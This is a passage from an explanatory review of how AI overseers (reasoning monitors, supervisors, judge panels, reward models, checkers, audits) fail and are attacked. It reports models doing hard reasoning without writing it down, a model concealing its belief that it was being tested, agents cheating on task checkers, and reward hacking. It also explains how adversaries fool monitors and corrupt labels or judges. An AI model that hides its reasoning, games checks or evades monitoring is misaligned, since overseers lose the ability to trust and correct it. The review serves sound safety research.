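The researchers' explanation for the false alarms may be more useful than the training. By their measure, one monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrongly flagged 54.7% of Qwen3-14B's responses and missed misbehaviour in only 2.3%. The researchers think monitors give too much weight to whether the reasoning mentions a cue and too little to whether the model rejected it. This would explain why more accurate models, which discussed cues and then resisted them, tended to set off more false alarms. If so, a developer could prompt the monitor to check whether the model ultimately followed the cue, though the researchers did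 not test that change on its own.

### Detecting a mistake in time to prevent it

Detecting misbehaviour is useful only if somebody can still act on it. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), Canale and Soulis measured whether a supervisor's intervention changes the outcome. Small language models did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as compensating customers for late deliveries. A supervisor saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it happened. The supervisor could replace one action per run with one it chose, and the original agent then continued alone.

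Every supervisor saw the same 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. Canale and Soulis restarted each run from the point of intervention five times with the new action and five times with the agent's own action. The difference in success rates is the effect of the intervention, so supervisors got no credit when the agent would have recovered anyway.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in successful runs | Gain in success on failing runs |
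|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points |

As supervisors, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol had identical miss and false alarm rates, but DeepSeek's interventions gained 13 points more. A correction based on those rates would not account for that difference.

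The difference seems to come from when and how the supervisors intervened. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to act early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read a document or record, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent could still make the same mistake after reading it. GPT-6.1 Sol diagnosed the same failures much better afterwards, when it was shown the whole run and told that it had failed, and its suggested corrections then gained 45.2 points. In 40% of the runs, its live intervention came before the step it later identified as the one to change. None of the three other supervisors that took both tests showed a clear gap between them. A developer who chose a monitor for its skill at explaining past failures could therefore choose badly.

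These were honest mistakes by small models, and 71% of the runs were heading for failure. Canale and Soulis subtracted five points for each intervention, so whether a supervisor helps overall depends heavily on how common failures are. If DeepSeek intervened in 12% of successful runs, as it did here, and the penalty was the only effect of those interventions, it would do more harm than good once fewer than about 1.5% of runs were heading for failure. The 12% comes from only three interventions, so this threshold is very rough. Most of the successful runs also came from a stronger agent that produced none of the failing ones. Supervisors could have used that agent's style as a clue that a run would succeed, although a check on additional runs found no sign that they did.

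### Why written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

A developer cannot tell from a rising miss rate whether the monitor is at fault or the evidence it reads has become less informative. The distinction matters because a better monitor cannot find a plan that the model never wrote down. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well anyone can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from many organisations, argued that a model's written reasoning offers an unusual opportunity to detect an intention to misbehave, but that this opportunity may be fragile.

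UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning on hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning contains when told to, although the institute has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

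In one of UK AISI's simulations, a monitor that saw only actions caught recent models less often than earlier ones. A miss rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's, even if the monitor and the staged tasks are the same. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) assesses monitorability indirectly, by how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control that reasoning on request. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls both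 indirect measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

An explicit failure model can add advance warning to a measured miss rate, because a developer who knows these causes can expect a new model to be harder to monitor before anyone has tested it. But the account is incomplete. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) points out that researchers have yet to establish whether greater control over reasoning lowers monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its written reasoning to produce the answer, so the ability to do without that reasoning cannot explain every failure. That study tested only harmless behaviour and did not identify the mechanism.

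Identifying why a monitor fails can also suggest a fix. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) addresses one cause, reasoning that lacks the information a monitor needs, by training models to keep as much information as possible about their output in their reasoning. This restored much of the monitorability of models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded, and made the behaviour of ordinary models easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. Rewarding a model when the monitor approves of its reasoning, a more obvious approach, risks making the monitor less reliable because the model can learn to exploit it, just as policies learn to exploit judges.

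*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a few indicators of how monitorable their models are. The proposal combines explicit diagnosis with black-box measurement. To choose the indicators, researchers need a theory of how monitoring fails, but outside evaluators can then track them over time without knowing how any particular model works.

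### Turning internal activity into text

If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors may have to read the models' internal activity instead. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity.

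*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's internal activity into text. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal state. Nobody has to label examples or decide in advance what to look for.

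During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported such findings with other methods. In another test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those that could read the descriptions did better than those that could not.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a description might help rebuild the numbers but get some details wrong. Similarly, the labels on a reward model's readable features may not match what the features do. Investigators running an audit can tolerate such errors because they have time to check each lead. A monitor that reads millions of actions cannot check them all, and would need a false alarm rate far below 1% to be useful when misbehaviour is rare.

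Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the two approaches more directly. They selected individual neurons in open models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than black-box classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a classifier is usually the better detector when labels are plentiful. The neurons require no labels, so they are most attractive for rare or new kinds of misbehaviour that random audits almost never find.

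Any such detector still needs staged cases to measure its misses and a very large number of harmless ones to measure its false alarms.

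## When the overseer is attacked

An adversary may deliberately look for an overseer's mistakes. How well a developer can protect the overseer depends on what the adversary controls, which may be the cases the overseer sees, the calibration labels, or some of the judges on a panel.

### Chosen cases

Suppose an overseer is wrong on 1% of cases. If an adversary tries 300 independent cases, the chance that at least one fools the overseer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would need an error rate under about 0.017%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 17,500 labelled cases on which the overseer makes no errors. The calculation covers only an adversary who tries cases at random. One who learns from each failure may find mistakes that random sampling would almost never find.

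An accuracy figure limits how often the overseer errs on average over cases from some distribution, but the adversary doesn't draw from that distribution. A worst-case guarantee rules out errors on every case in some set, so it holds whichever of those cases the adversary picks. Multicalibration gives a guarantee between these two, but it is loose for small groups, and the adversary can take every case from a single small group.

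An explicit model of failure can give a worst-case guarantee for a narrow class of cases. A program that compares a hotel booking with a flight's arrival date will catch every mismatch if it has the right dates, but it won't catch other mistakes.

An imperfect overseer can still be useful if the adversary has to practise on it while it is in use. An overseer that catches 99% of attempts raises an average of 99 alarms before it misses an attempt, and the developer can respond to the first few. This protection disappears if the adversary can practise on a copy.

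### Certified robustness

Randomised smoothing is a standard way to get a worst-case guarantee from a neural network. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common verdict. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, gives the size of the resulting guarantee as

*r* = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)].

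Here σ is the size of the noise, *p*₁ is a lower confidence limit on the share of copies that receive the winning verdict, and *p*₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ is the function *z* from signal detection theory. If *p*₁ is 84% and *p*₂ is 16%, *r* is about equal to σ. A change to the input smaller than *r* cannot alter the verdict, even if an attacker chooses it.

The certificate guarantees only that small changes to the input will not change the verdict, which may still be wrong. With text, it isn't obvious what counts as small. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models against changes that preserve meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. It reports stronger guarantees with less computation than earlier methods, which needed a great deal of repeated sampling and still gave loose bounds. But a certificate of this kind does not apply when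 an adversary writes a bad answer from scratch, because that answer is not a small change to an existing one.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, apply the same idea to changes in the reward model itself. An answer's advantage is its reward minus its group's average. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, so the worst mistakes are those that get the sign wrong. They calculate how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to reverse the sign:

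Δ = |advantage| / (distance of the answer's internal features from the group's average).

They then multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the change they want to guard against. If ε is 0.1, an answer with an advantage of 0.6 and a distance of 2 has a Δ of 0.3 and keeps two thirds of its advantage. If the advantage were 0.1 at the same distance, Δ would be 0.05 and the multiplier would be −1, so training would push in the opposite direction.

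In one test, a small model, Pythia 1B, learned to summarise online posts, with a larger reward model serving as the ground truth. With the new method, 60% of its summaries beat human-written ones, compared with 21% under ordinary training. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the two methods did about equally well, and a rival method did better than both. When the KL penalty was very small, the new method did not prevent a collapse in quality.

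Some evidence suggests that the benefit extends beyond what the certificate covers. When Ono and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's input, answers with a larger Δ kept the sign of their advantage more often, with a rank correlation of 0.67. But random noise is much weaker than an adversary. An answer that the reward model greatly overrates can have a large advantage and therefore a large Δ, so the method treats it as reliable.

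### Corrupted calibration labels

Statistical correction relies on its labels, but a few false labels cause only limited error in prediction-powered inference. If the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, is calibrated on 100 good and 100 bad answers, it accepts 30 of the bad ones. If an adversary relabels ten of these as good, the judge's measured average error falls from ten points to five, and the estimate for a model that is right half the time rises from 50% to 55%. Changing 5% of the labels cannot move this estimate by more than five points, because each label counts for only 1/200 of the average.

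Rogan-Gladen also gives 55% here, but it can do much worse when the judge is weak and the mix of answers changes. Suppose the judge is 60% accurate on both good and bad answers, and the model under test is right 20% of the time. If the adversary again relabels ten accepted bad answers, the estimate rises from 20% to 35%.

Rules learned from corrupted labels are harder to protect. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys what learning can achieve when an adversary may corrupt only randomly chosen examples. If the adversary can change only the labels, learning can still succeed at any corruption rate below one half, given enough data and a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. If the adversary can also replace the cases, no method can guarantee an error rate below ε once the corruption rate reaches ε/(1 + ε).

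To prove this, let ε be 5%, and suppose two candidate rules agree on 95% of cases and disagree on a rare kind that makes up the other 5%. The adversary can corrupt 4.76% of the examples, and replaces each with a rare case that has the wrong label. Honest rare cases now make up 95.24% × 5%, or 4.76%, of the data, so the rare kind appears with each label equally often. The data look the same whichever rule is true, and a learner that chooses the wrong one errs on 5% of cases. An adversary who can also choose which examples to corrupt is more dangerous. Diochnos shows that even a modest number of such changes can make a learner that picks the best-fitting rule choose a very inaccurate one.

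The developer also has to guess how much of the data is corrupt. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) study tests that decide which of two known distributions produced a partly corrupted dataset. They construct examples where a test designed for slightly too little corruption does no better than chance, however much data it has. Allowing for slightly too much corruption can require far more data. They also prove that deleting true data is about as harmful as adding false data, if the adversary can delete a slightly larger share. A developer therefore has to prevent tampering with which answers are included in a calibration set, as well as with their labels.

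A rule based on an understanding of how the overseer fails does not depend on calibration labels, so an attacker who corrupts the labels does not change the rule. The evidence that the rule works may still depend on them. A trusted person can check the labels by redoing a random sample. If 5% of the labels are false, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one false label.

### Corrupted judges

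Suppose four honest judges score an answer 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10, and an adversary controls a fifth judge. The fifth judge can lower the mean from 7 to 5.6 by giving a zero. The median stays at 7 whatever score the fifth judge gives, because it depends only on the middle score.

Statisticians describe this situation with Huber's contamination model, in which each judge is honest with probability 1 − α and otherwise gives a score the adversary chooses. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of the scores that an adversary must control to move the result arbitrarily far. If scores have no upper limit, the adversary needs only one score to do this to the mean, but it needs about half of the scores to do it to the median.

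*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies this theory to panels of language-model judges that score several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. It replaces the panel's mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. Unlike a separate median for each quality, the geometric median can discount a judge whose scores each look plausible alone but whose combination of scores is far from the other judges'.

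Their guarantee assumes that honest judges are right on average, that judges err independently and that α averages less than one half. With *N* judges, it holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−*N*β²/2), where β is a safety margin below ½ − α:

error ≤ ρ × (1 − α − β) / √(1 − 2α − 2β).

The radius ρ depends on how noisy the honest judges are and does not shrink as the panel grows. The factor after it is 1.03 when α + β is 0.2 and 3.6 when α + β is 0.49. There is also a proof that no method can remove all the error caused by corruption, however many judges there are.

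For realistic panels, though, the probability is too low to be useful. With three judges it cannot exceed 31%, which Acharya and colleagues acknowledge is uninformative, and with β at 0.2 it takes 150 judges to reach 95%. Shared errors weaken the guarantee further. They found that three of their judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Their version of the guarantee for correlated judges is uninformative unless the panel is equivalent to more than four independent judges, and at the correlations they measured, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.2.

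The experiments used 13 open models, mostly in panels of three, and replaced some of their scores at random. With 30% of the scores replaced by random extremes, one panel's typical error on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. When the false scores were all zeros or mirror images of the true ones, the two methods performed similarly. With no corruption, the geometric median was at most 6.4% worse than the mean.

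The geometric median had its largest advantage over the mean when 40% of the scores were replaced by values far outside the scale. Its error was 9.2, compared with 4,951 for the mean, but an error of 9.2 is still useless on a scale from 0 to 4. Discarding impossible scores would have prevented both errors. With 40% of scores corrupted, about 35% of answers had at least two corrupted judges out of three, which is too many for any median to correct.

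The experiments also don't test shared errors, the failure that matters most for panels. They corrupted each judge separately, but real judges often make the same mistake, and if every judge on a panel has the same bias, the median has it too.

Suppose five judges vote on whether an answer is good, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If half of each judge's errors fall on the same 5% of cases and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on all of those cases and a few others, for a total error rate of 5.1%. The table adds an adversary who makes some of the judges vote wrongly every time.

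| Judges the adversary controls | Panel's error rate, independent errors | Panel's error rate, errors shared on 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

The panel becomes unreliable well before the adversary controls a majority of the judges. A breakdown point of one half means only that a minority can't move the result arbitrarily far, and a minority can still do serious harm. With two corrupted judges, one honest mistake is enough to swing the vote, so shared errors help the panel slightly because overlapping mistakes leave fewer cases in which any honest judge is wrong. An adversary who can choose the cases doesn't need to corrupt any judges, since it can pick from the 5% that fool all of them.

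A developer who knows which models share training data or misconceptions can avoid putting them on the same panel of judges, although using different model families removes only some of the shared errors.

### Repairing known weaknesses

The best recent test of how far repairing an overseer protects it against stronger attackers is *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which studies programs that check AI agents' work. The researchers first ran each checker in a separate workspace that the agent could not alter. A weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then looked for ways to pass without doing the task. Each time it succeeded, the same model repaired the checker and searched again, for up to 15 rounds. The system accepted a repair only after confirming that honest solutions still passed.

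They then asked stronger models to cheat on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded in cheating and how often it passed when asked to do the task honestly.

| | Cheating without help | Cheating with a guide to published weaknesses | Cheating with the checker's code | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original checker** | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
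| **Separate workspace only** | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| **After all repairs** | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The repairs also worked against attackers that had played no part in making them. The success rate without help fell from 43.5% to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 23.2% to 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Published weaknesses became almost useless to attackers. But an attacker who could read the repaired code still succeeded in most attempts, so patching known failures gave much less protection against an attacker who could look for others.

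The results suggest ways to make repairs more effective. Letting the weak model read the checker's code while it searched for weaknesses made up for some of its lack of skill. When the weak model couldn't read the code, Opus 5, which could, had a success rate of 91.2% after all the repairs. Repeating the search and repair over several rounds also helped. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 successful attacks in advance and made a single repair, with the same kinds of checks on honest solutions, the rate was 83.3%. Later rounds helped less, as the rate fell by 19 points in the first two rounds and only four in the last five. Without the checks on honest solutions, the final rate was slightly lower, at 57.5%, but the success rate for honest attempts fell to 71.2%, partly because the repaired checkers rejected good work.

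The separate workspace did more than any single patch could because it removed a whole class of weaknesses at once. The failure-mode model behind it is useful because it describes what an attacker must be able to change, so the developer does not have to list everything the attacker might do with that ability.

Reward models are harder to repair because nobody can read their code and patch a faulty line. Adversarial training adds their failures to the training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a second model to find poor answers that a reward model scored highly. They then retrained the reward model using about 1,000 of these answers as examples to reject. After two rounds, the same search no longer found such answers.

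Encouragingly, the benefit carried over to ordinary training, where policies are not trained to attack the reward model. Policies trained on the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined, although their best quality was only slightly higher. But the reported attacks on the hardened models came from the procedure used to train them, so the results don't show how well the models would withstand a different kind of attack.

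The protection may not be general. The search found different weaknesses in different reward models, and attacks on one model seldom worked on another. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the trained policies worse, probably because the examples were too similar. The search also relied on disagreement between two reward models, so it could miss errors that both shared, as ensembles can. The whole process took about three times as much computing power as ordinary training.

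A broader training goal may carry over better than a list of attacks. *reWordBench* (2025) starts from the observation that nobody can list every way in which an input might be unusual. The researchers therefore trained reward models to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

α × (score of answer − score of paraphrase)².

The models also became more robust to other kinds of changes they had not been trained on. The developer only has to know one general fact, that rewording an answer shouldn't change its quality. But the benchmark's changes are fixed in advance, whereas an adversary can keep looking for one that works. The penalty also can't correct the score of an answer that the reward model overrates in every wording.

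### Random audits

Even if an adversary can choose any case, it cannot control which cases people check if the developer picks them at random afterwards. A random audit therefore gives a valid measure of the error rate on the adversary's cases without any theory of the attack. This is the black-box approach's strongest tool against an adversary, though it depends on people recognising bad actions.

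Audits can also deter. In an inspection game, a standard model in economics, an agent gains *g* from misbehaving unobserved and loses *L* if an auditor checks. The auditor pays *c* for each check and gains *d* from catching misbehaviour. If neither side commits to a plan in advance, each settles at a rate that leaves the other indifferent:

audit rate = *g* / (*g* + *L*), and misbehaviour rate = *c* / *d*.

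Suppose *c*/*d* is 5%. If *L* is nine times *g*, the agent misbehaves in 5% of its actions and the auditor checks 10% of them. If the developer makes the penalty harsher by raising *L* to 99 times *g*, the auditor checks only 1% of actions, and the agent still misbehaves in 5%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor.

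If the developer commits the auditor in advance to checking slightly more than 10% of actions in the first case, a rational agent no longer gains from misbehaving and stops. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies commitments of this kind for people who may misreport their assets when applying for benefits. The auditor can fix the audit rates beforehand or commit to a policy that sets them after seeing everyone's reports. Under one of the paper's assumptions, the more flexible policy is no better, so fixed rates announced in advance may be enough.

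Both papers rely on the agent responding to incentives, and it isn't clear what penalty would deter an AI system. Without deterrence, random audits work only against repeated misbehaviour. If people check 1% of actions at random, they have a 95% chance of catching an agent that misbehaves 300 times, but only a 1% chance of catching one that needs to misbehave just once.
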